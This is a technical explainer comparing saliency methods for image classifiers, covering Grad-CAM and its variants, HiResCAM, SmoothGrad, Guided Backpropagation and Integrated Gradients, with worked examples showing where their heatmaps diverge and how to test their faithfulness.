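# Comparing Saliency Methods for an Image Classifier: How Grad-CAM and Its Alternatives Differ, and How to Test Them

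## What a saliency map is and why one prediction can have several

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image that scores how much each location mattered to an image classifier's output. People use these maps to check models that are too large to inspect line by line. If a network labels a photograph "boat", the map should show which parts of the photograph led to that label. Many algorithms produce saliency maps, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME. Two algorithms applied to the same prediction often agree only roughly, and sometimes they rank the parts of the image quite differently. Much of this disagreement arises because "mattered" can be defined precisely in several ways.

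### From pixels to a score

The classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. It passes the grid through a stack of layers, with weights learned in training, and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over all classes. For example, logits of 5 for "boat", 3 for "dock" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and under 0.01.

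Whether a heatmap explains the logit or the probability matters, because the probability also depends on the other classes. If covering a patch lowers the "dock" logit from 3 to 1 and leaves the "boat" logit at 5, the probability of "boat" rises to 0.98 even though its logit has not changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, takes the logit as the quantity to explain. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which proposes a new method, uses the probability for its class-specific maps.

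In a convolutional network (CNN), most layers slide small filters over the grid. A filter covers a few neighbouring cells at a time, and its responses at all positions form a new grid, called a feature map. An early filter might respond to vertical edges, and a much later one to something like a wheel. The grids get smaller in later layers. In ResNet-50, a common CNN, an image of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each map keeps the layout of the image, so its top-left cell mostly reflects the top left of the photograph.

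A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each list with a weighted mix of all the lists. Information can cross the whole image in a single layer, whereas in a CNN it spreads outward a little at a time. A patch's list in a late layer may therefore hold information from the far side of the image, which is a problem for any method that infers locations from an inner layer.

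The other ingredient is the gradient. For a chosen logit, it gives how fast that logit changes as each input number changes and the rest stay fixed. If a pixel's gradient is 0.02, raising that pixel by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.002. One backward pass through the network computes these values for every pixel, and for the cells of any feature map in between. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses "saliency map" only for an image of these pixel gradients, but the broader sense covers any heatmap of importance scores.

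### What fixes a map

Saliency methods are post-hoc, meaning they analyze a trained model without changing its weights. Reproducing a map requires the model, the image, the target class, the method, and any settings the method does not specify.

The target class is the class whose score the map concerns, and it need not be the one the model predicted. *What Pixels Are Enough?* compares two maps of the same photograph, an ice-cream sundae with chocolate on top, made with the same settings but different target classes. The map for "ice cream" highlighted the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, while the map for "chocolate sauce" highlighted the brown drizzle.

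Changing the target does not always change which regions the map highlights, though. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a CNN to count atmospheric rivers, long bands of water vapour, in climate simulations. For one image, the network correctly chose "two or more". Except for methods whose maps were too noisy to read, the heatmaps for that class and for the rejected class "zero" had roughly the same patterns with opposite signs. This is reasonable, since evidence for two rivers is also evidence against there being none.

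Settings are easier to overlook. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered portions of one photograph with grey squares of various sizes, and only the bigger squares gave a map that concentrated on the main subject. Sarpong and Commey boil the hidden choices down to five:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
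- which reference input to compare the image with
- which path to follow from the reference to the image
- which neighbourhood of altered inputs to sample
- what quantity to pass back through the layers

Users, they observe, rarely see these choices.

### What "important" can mean

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) lists five definitions of a pixel's contribution from earlier work: sensitivity, relevance, local influence, Shapley values and filter activations. Three quantities cover most of these definitions.

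**Sensitivity**, or the gradient, is how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in a pixel. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) objects that, strictly speaking, this explains only how the score varies around the prediction, not the prediction itself.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The prediction is much more sensitive to the second investment, where each extra dollar adds $10 rather than $1.05. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000 (misprinted as $1,000 in the paper). The two rankings therefore disagree even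 in a linear model. Sensitivity is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but explaining where the $115,000 came from requires the contributions. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the two quantities also have different units, since sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input and contribution in units of output.

**Removal effect** is how far the score falls when a region of the image is removed. The network needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing it with a fill such as grey or blur.

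**Sharing** divides a total among the pixels so that their shares add up to it. Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the image's score and the score of a baseline image, often a black one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Lapuschkin and colleagues use, divides the image's score.

Removal and sharing sound alike, and for a linear model with zero as both fill and baseline they coincide. They part ways when pixels work together. Sarpong and Commey use about the smallest example there is, a "model" that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂. One can picture a boat detector that needs both the hull and the mast. At the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), sharing gives each input ½. Moving the point to (2, 1), where the score is 2, pulls all the quantities apart:

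| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Removal effect, with 0 as the fill | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Share, with baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share, with baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Removing either input reduces the score from 2 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 2, and the effects add up to twice the score. When the score is shared between the inputs, the shares must add up to the score itself. One way to share it, the Shapley value, averages what each input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The input added last contributes the full 2, and each input is last in half the orders, so each gets 1. In the bottom row, the baseline already contains x₁, so x₂ gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey, who make the same change of baseline at (1, 1), call this "disagreement without error".

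If a photograph shows two boats and the classifier needs only one, covering either boat barely lowers the score, so a method that covers one region at a time assigns little importance to either. A method that divides credit between regions gives each boat about half. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses another definition, the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the model to recognise the class, which should highlight only one boat.

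Zero can also be a poor stand-in for "absent". Mamalakis and colleagues consider sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0). The output of 1 comes entirely from the cosine, yet the gradient is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. A removal method that fills with zeros also fails to credit X₂, because both inputs are already zero and replacing them changes nothing. Likewise, if an image classifier relies on a dark region, painting that region black will not reveal it.

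Real networks behave this way too. Ancona and colleagues tested a small CNN for handwritten digits on an image of a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while blanking one pixel at a time did not. When they deleted pixels in the order of each ranking, the single-pixel ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the Integrated Gradients ranking changed it more. They interpret the two methods as "solving two different goals", with one capturing each pixel on its own and the other capturing pixels acting together. One number per pixel is too little to record how pixels combine. Ancona and colleagues prove that the scores of the five methods they study can add up correctly for every group of pixels only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same map.

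So two correct computations can give different heatmaps for the same prediction. Either map can still misrepresent the model, and detecting that requires a separate test.

### Faithfulness and localisation

A map's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used, and its localisation is how well it overlaps an object that people have marked. The two are easy to confuse because a good classifier often does use the object. The difference is clearest when a classifier predicts the correct label using a part of the image outside the object.

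Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep CNN with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns and passes the result to a linear model. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with 20 object classes. Both models did well on boats, with average precision of 77 per cent for the network and 71 per cent for the Fisher vector model. But the network's LRP maps followed the outline of the boat, while the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture. In some photographs the boats themselves received negative scores because they hid part of the water. The Fisher vector model also classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

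For a model like that, a faithful map highlights the water. It would score badly on localisation because the marked box surrounds the boat. A map that covered the hull would score well even though it was wrong about the model. Mamalakis and colleagues make the same point about their climate data. Experts had outlined the atmospheric rivers, but those outlines cannot serve as the correct answer for a heatmap because the CNN may use information outside them.

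A heatmap alone cannot show whether the model relies on background or the map is inaccurate. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the object boxes by the average inside, and took a high ratio as a sign that the model relies on background. Someone who assumed that the model recognises boats properly would take the same ratio as a sign that the map is bad.

Settling this requires evidence from outside the map, such as the same study's tests on horse images. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag near the bottom edge, and the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one such photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified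 it as a horse. These edits are much better evidence of whether a model relies on the tag than the heatmap that prompted them.

*Feature salience* (2026) compared models trained on images with watermarks tied to one class, watermarks spread evenly, or no watermarks. How much importance the heatmaps gave to the watermark depended mainly on low-level properties of the test image, such as sharp edges and corners, and hardly at all on what the model had learned. A bright spot on a watermark is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model relies on a shortcut. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), for example, LRP maps pointed to a logo in the corner of the image as part of the reason for the high accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image model. That diagnosis may well be correct, but the maps alone are not enough to establish it.

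A sensible-looking map deserves as much suspicion as an odd one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand the model, whether or not it represents the model faithfully. Most people hope to see the heatmap highlight the boat, so they are least likely to check a map that does.

### The families of methods

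Most saliency methods belong to one of three families, based on how they produce a heatmap from the network. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) puts game-theoretic methods such as the Shapley value in a separate group, and traces many methods across the groups back to the idea of removing a feature.

- Class activation methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, weight the feature maps of one layer by their bearing on the target class and add them up into a coarse heatmap.
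- Pixel gradient and relevance methods, such as Integrated Gradients and LRP, work backwards from the score to the input and give every pixel its own value.
- Perturbation methods, such as LIME, cover or alter parts of the image, run the model again, and compute importance from the changes in its output.

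## Grad-CAM and other class activation maps

Class activation methods differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps. The original method, CAM, takes its weights from the network's final layer, so it works only on networks that end in a particular way. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to set the weights instead, so it works on almost any CNN without retraining. Most later methods in the family change only one or two of its steps.

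### The steps of Grad-CAM

Here, y is the logit of the target class, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid.

1. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and run the image through the network to get that layer's feature maps.
2. Run a backward pass from y to get the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every cell of every channel.
3. Average the gradients over each channel, which gives one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
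4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results: M(i, j) = Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j).
5. Set negative values to zero: L(i, j) = max(0, M(i, j)).
6. Enlarge L to the size of the image and rescale it, typically so that its values run from 0 to 1.

Some software called Grad-CAM departs from this recipe. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that start from the softmax probability instead of the logit, so the gradient also depends on the other classes' logits. Other implementations average only the positive gradients in step 3.

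A Grad-CAM map is coarse because it has only one value for each cell of the chosen layer. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16, an older CNN, and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50, where each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the map only interpolates smoothly between these values, so the soft edge of a Grad-CAM blob carries no information about the object's outline. This affects thin objects most. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation network, it missed the bicycles in one photograph, which they suggest may have been because of the 14 by 14 grid. To get finer detail, they proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation. The result looks sharp, but all of its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation.

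Step 5 removes the evidence against the class by setting negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues do this because locations with negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. It helps to find objects, since keeping the negative values raised the localisation error on the ImageNet benchmark from about 60 to 75 per cent. But a zero in the finished map may now mean that the location had no effect on the logit, that it counted against the class, or that evidence for and against the class cancelled out in step 4. If the Fisher vector model's maps had left out negative values, the boats that hid the water would have looked unimportant rather than like evidence against the class.

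Localisation error is also a poor way to evaluate such choices. Selvaraju and colleagues took the absolute value of every gradient, which removes the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class. The localisation error fell slightly, to 58 per cent. As they point out, most ImageNet images contain only one class, so a map can highlight the object without being specific to the class.

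The rescaling in step 6 hides how much evidence there was. The strongest location comes out bright red whether its raw value was 30 or 0.03, so brightness can't be compared between images, or between two classes in one image. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability below 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still picked out the cat. They reasonably present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also means that a clear map of a cat is no sign that the model recognised one. The raw maximum keeps some of the information that rescaling removes, and in another test they used a threshold on it to reject classes that were absent from the image. The values from before step 6 are therefore worth saving.

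### What averaging the gradients can hide

Step 3 causes a less obvious problem, which a grid of four cells and two channels is enough to show.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2, gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The average gradient is −½ for channel 1 and ½ for channel 2. At the top left, Grad-CAM computes −½ × 4 = −2, which step 5 sets to zero. At the bottom right, it computes ½ × 2 = 1. The finished map shows only the bottom right.

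Yet the gradient at the top left, the one place where channel 1 is active, is positive. The three negative gradients come from cells where channel 1 is not active at all, and they outweigh the one that matters. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoid this by skipping the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own location and then adds up the channels:

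H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

This gives 1 × 4 = 4 at the top left and 2 × 2 = 4 at the bottom right, so the map has the same value at both corners.

Which map is right depends on what the network does after this layer. Suppose only one fully connected layer remains, which multiplies every cell of every channel by its own weight and adds the products to a constant, the bias. The gradients are then those weights, and the logit is 4 + 4 plus the bias, with each corner contributing 4. Grad-CAM leaves one of the corners out. Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a "counterfactual" map, which flips the sign of the gradients to show regions whose removal would make the model more confident. Here it would highlight the top left, although setting that activation to zero would lower the logit by 4.

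Draelos and Carin prove that in any CNN that ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows each location's exact contribution to the class score. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has that guarantee in networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

They also compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, using a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 that they had altered to end in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM's average distance from the correct map ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. HiResCAM's was zero, as the proof guarantees. Although Grad-CAM's maps strayed from the network's computation, they overlapped the marked objects a little better. Their mean overlap was 31.8 per cent on the ResNet, against 29.1 for HiResCAM, and 29.4 per cent on the DenseNet, against 28.9. (Overlap is the area common to map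 and object, divided by the area that either covers.) Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also found Grad-CAM's bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes.

### When the map is the class score, rearranged

Averaging the gradients does no harm if the network itself averages. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, another common CNN, end in global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, followed by a single linear layer. With wₖ for the weight of channel k and b for the bias, the logit is

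y = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Raising any one cell of channel k by a small amount raises the channel's mean by 1/Z of that amount, and hence the logit by wₖ/Z of it. The gradient is the same in every cell of the channel, so the average in step 3 is also wₖ/Z. Adding up the map from step 4 over all cells then gives

Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ (wₖ/Z) Aₖ(i, j) = y − b

Before step 5, the Grad-CAM map divides the logit, minus its bias, among the cells. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at this layer, up to a constant factor that rescaling removes. The gradients in the four-cell example could not occur here, because channel 1 in that example has different gradients in different cells. Since the logit is a sum over cells, each cell's share equals the effect on the logit of setting that cell to zero.

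*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) checked the identity on a DenseNet-121 with 10 by 10 cells. On eight X-rays, the maps computed from gradients and from the final weights differed by at most 0.0000153, against a peak value of about 31. The paper concludes that such a map is not an independent measurement of the decision. The map shows where the evidence lies, but the score already reflects how much evidence there is, so a doctor who takes a strong heatmap as further support for a high score is counting the same evidence twice.

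The identity no longer holds once step 5 removes the negative values. For example, two cells worth 5 and −3 add 2 to the logit, but the finished map shows only the 5. The identity also applies to cells of the last layer, not to pixels. Each cell responds to an area of the photograph much larger than the square beneath it, but enlarging the map treats the evidence as if it came from that square. The vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues tested has no pooling head, and its Grad-CAM maps were far less concentrated.

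### What the variants change

Grad-CAM++ is meant to handle objects of different sizes better than Grad-CAM does. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an example with three channels that respond to different parts or copies of an object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. The gradient is 1 wherever a channel is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all 80 cells, which gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest pattern is then about 13 per cent as bright as the largest, although every active cell has the same gradient. A second, smaller boat could therefore fade from the map.

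Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients only. The weight of channel k becomes

Σᵢⱼ βₖ(i, j) × max(0, gₖ(i, j))

where gₖ is the gradient. The coefficient that implementations use simplifies to βₖ(i, j) = 1 / (2 + Sₖ gₖ(i, j)), with Sₖ the sum of the channel's activations. If the gradient is zero, so is the coefficient.

Lerma and Lucas doubt that the Grad-CAM++ coefficient β achieves much. Its derivation treats β as a constant, although β depends on the activations. They liken this to solving ax = x² for a by differentiating both sides, which gives a = 2x when the answer is x. They also ran VGG-16 on 10,000 images and found that β was nearly always close to ½. At that value, Grad-CAM++ gives practically the same map as Grad-CAM with only positive gradients, which would explain why Grad-CAM++ often outperforms the original Grad-CAM.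 Occasionally the denominator of β comes close to zero, and they recorded coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101.

LayerCAM multiplies gradients by activations at each location, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero. The two methods agree in the four-cell example because the activation is zero wherever the gradient is negative. They differ when several channels are active in the same cell and one of them has a negative gradient. HiResCAM subtracts that channel's contribution, while LayerCAM ignores it.

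Score-CAM does not use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, scales its values to between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. The target class's score then determines that map's weight. On ResNet-50 this takes 2,048 extra runs. Since the multiplication darkens the image where the map's values are low, the weights also depend on how the network responds to darkened areas.

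Eigen-CAM is the only method here that does not use the target class. It treats the activations at each location as a list of numbers, finds the direction in which these lists are largest overall (the first principal component), and maps how far each location's list extends in that direction. It gives the same map for "boat" and "dock", so it can show what dominates the layer but not why the network preferred one class.

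On the four-cell example the methods give these values, before any rescaling:

| Method | What multiplies the activation | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Channel's average gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | Channel's average positive gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the channel's positive gradients | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at the location | 4 | 4 |
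| HiResCAM | Gradient at the location | 4 | 4 |
| Eigen-CAM | Channel's part in the main direction | 4 | 0 |

Score-CAM is missing because its weights require running an actual network. Eigen-CAM shows only the top left, where the activation is largest, and Grad-CAM shows only the bottom right. Some software produces the map in the second row and labels it Grad-CAM.

With a pooling head, most of these differences disappear at the last layer. Each channel has the same gradient at every position, so LayerCAM is identical to Grad-CAM restricted to positive gradients, and Grad-CAM++ is usually close to both. The methods still differ in how they treat channels that count against the class. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM subtract these channels from the map, while LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ leave them out.

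The choice of variant can still change a conclusion about the model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how far the heatmaps of three chest X-ray classifiers shifted during fine-tuning. The most stable network was InceptionV3 according to LayerCAM but DenseNet201 according to Grad-CAM++.

### Which layer to use

The last convolutional layer is the usual choice because its channels respond to whole parts of objects and still record where those parts are. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for "tiger cat" at many layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the maps located the cat less well at layers closer to the input. Earlier layers have finer grids, but they respond to edges and other small patterns that many classes share. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers gave similar maps, but the maps changed more where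 the network shrinks its grid.

Moving to an earlier layer also brings back the averaging problem. Even in a network with a pooling head, the gradient is constant across a channel only at the layer that feeds the pooling. At earlier layers it varies from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM averages out this variation. HiResCAM keeps the variation but loses its guarantee. At the input, HiResCAM becomes gradient times input, a much noisier pixel-level method. A finer map from an earlier layer therefore differs from a later layer's map in more than resolution.

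### Do the maps for two classes differ?

A method can use the target class and still produce nearly the same map for two classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested for this on four CNNs with ImageNet photographs. They sampled 1,000 images for each network and kept those it classified correctly. For each image, they made a map for each of the network's top two classes, took the most important 5 per cent of pixels in each map, and measured how many pixels the two sets shared. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below one half.

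That is a lenient standard, since two random sets of this size would share only about 5 per cent of their pixels. Grad-CAM met it on only one network.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
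| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

(Ablation-CAM weights each channel by how much the class score falls when that channel is set to zero.)

CASE, the only method that passed everywhere, comes from the same paper as the test, and its design suits the test. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. The maps for two classes should therefore overlap less, whether or not their logits depend on different evidence.

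The results are p-values, which do not measure the size of the overlap. Grad-CAM's p-values were 1 on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which suggests a typical overlap above one half. Its p-value on ConvNeXt-Large was 0.87, which is inconclusive.

The results for DenseNet-201, the apparent exception, depended on the layer. When Williamson and colleagues switched from its last convolution to the normalisation layer just before the pooling, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. They attribute the passes at the convolution to sparse, selective features, since fewer than 20 of its channels were active for a typical class, against several hundred in the other networks. However, in the standard DenseNet-201 this convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier. A map from it leaves out most of what the classifier used, so it is hard to credit Grad-CAM for the passes.

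High overlap between two classes' maps can also be correct. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, Selvaraju and colleagues' maps for the two animals correctly fell in different places. But if a photograph shows one dog and the top two classes are similar breeds, both logits may well depend on the same head and fur. On ResNet-50, a map taken just before the pooling breaks down each logit exactly, except that it leaves out negative contributions, so overlap there mostly reflects evidence the two classes share.

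Such a pair of maps does not explain why the network chose one breed over the other. Grad-CAM can address that question directly if y is the difference between the two logits rather than either logit alone. With a pooling head, the map before step 5 then divides that difference among locations, apart from the biases, and evidence that raises both logits equally cancels out.

The test is also a poor measure of how much the highlighted pixels matter. When Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5 per cent of pixels on ResNet-50, the model's confidence fell by an average of 0.13 to 0.14 for all six methods. On VGG-19, the drops were larger for LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147), which had both failed the class test, than for CASE (0.132).

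## Gradient and relevance methods that score single pixels

A class activation map has no finer resolution than the layer it comes from. Gradient and relevance methods avoid this limit by scoring individual pixels, but their maps are grainier and harder to read. In the formulas below, f(x) is the target class's logit for the image x, and xᵢ is the value of one colour channel of one pixel.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

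The plain gradient map shows the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ at every pixel. It usually looks like static that is somewhat denser around the object. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the match between this map and the regions a person would pick out as "rough at best".

The static in a gradient map could be accurate, since a network might depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from gradients that change sharply between nearly identical images. They gradually added a faint noise pattern to a photograph and tracked the gradient for one pixel. The last image looked the same as the first, and the network classified every image correctly, but the gradient fluctuated sharply.

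SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

On Inception v3, a common CNN, a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies changed little. The maps are softer and stay closer to the object, especially on a plain background. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found these maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, but they judged this by eye.

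The noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. About half the noisy copies of a black pixel, for example, have values below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining static to these invalid values and puts their share at up to 12.62 per cent. VarGrad, a related method included in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), maps the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

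### Saturation

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) is a model with a single input. Its output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. A boat detector whose score levels off once half the hull is visible would behave the same way, and with the full hull in view its gradient would be close to zero over the whole boat.

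SmoothGrad barely helps here. If x can range from 0 to 2, noise of 20 per cent of that range means σ = 0.4. Only about 0.6 per cent of the noisy copies then fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear model with no constant term, this gives each input's exact contribution, as in the investment example. But it doesn't solve saturation, since an input of 2 with a gradient of 0 still scores 0.

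Multiplying the gradient by the input tends to produce sharper-looking maps than the gradient alone, partly because the image itself remains visible in them. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. If black is encoded as 0, black pixels score zero whatever the network does with them, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

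### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most CNN layers end in a ReLU, a step that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. An ordinary backward pass lets a gradient g through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input z was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires g to be positive:

gradient passed on = g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

Suppose a class logit is f = 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3 × ReLU(x₁), with both inputs equal to 1. The true gradients are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative gradient of −3 during the backward pass and gives both inputs a score of 2. The map shows x₁ as support for the class, even though raising x₁ lowers the logit.

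The maps look like fine line drawings and supply the detail in Guided Grad-CAM. They were the sharpest that Smilkov and colleagues compared, but they often failed on plain backgrounds and seemed the worst at separating two classes in one photograph. Their outlines can also remain when random weights replace the learned ones, an effect the randomisation checks examine. The maps are also affected by saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) writes the saturating function as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 this ReLU is off, so no signal passes back through it.

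### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues propose looking at the gradient along the whole way from a baseline image x′ to the actual image, instead of only at the end:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

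The maps are still grainy on photographs, with bright specks along edges and textures. As with Input×Gradient, the image itself can show through in the map, because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline.

The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called **completeness**:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change in the function. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at points along the path. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5 per cent. If the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(x′), the calculation needs more points.

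Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values give each input ½. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one over the other "somewhat subjective".

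They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions that do single it out within a class of methods. These results concern how to divide the difference from a given baseline, not how to choose the baseline.

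### Choosing the baseline

For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1 with a baseline of 0 and a score of 0 with a baseline of 1. Both scores satisfy completeness, since f(2) − f(0) = 1 and f(2) − f(1) = 0. Every baseline passes this test because the test compares the sum of the scores with f at the input minus f at that same baseline.

A row of five pixels shows what this does to a picture. If 0 is black and 1 is white, the row 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 is a black ball on a white background. A simple "ball detector" adds up the darkness of the three middle pixels, f = (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) + (1 − x₄), which equals 3 here. The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours. The sampled version averages the maps for an all-black and an all-white baseline.

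| Baseline | Detector's output on the baseline | Each edge pixel of the ball | Centre pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred | 2⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ |
| Mean grey (½) | 1½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| Sampled, black and white | 1½ (average) | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| White | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The black baseline gives the ball a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero, and black would fail that check here. They found that a black image usually passes on real image models, and they used it as their default. Even when it passes, black pixels still score zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them.

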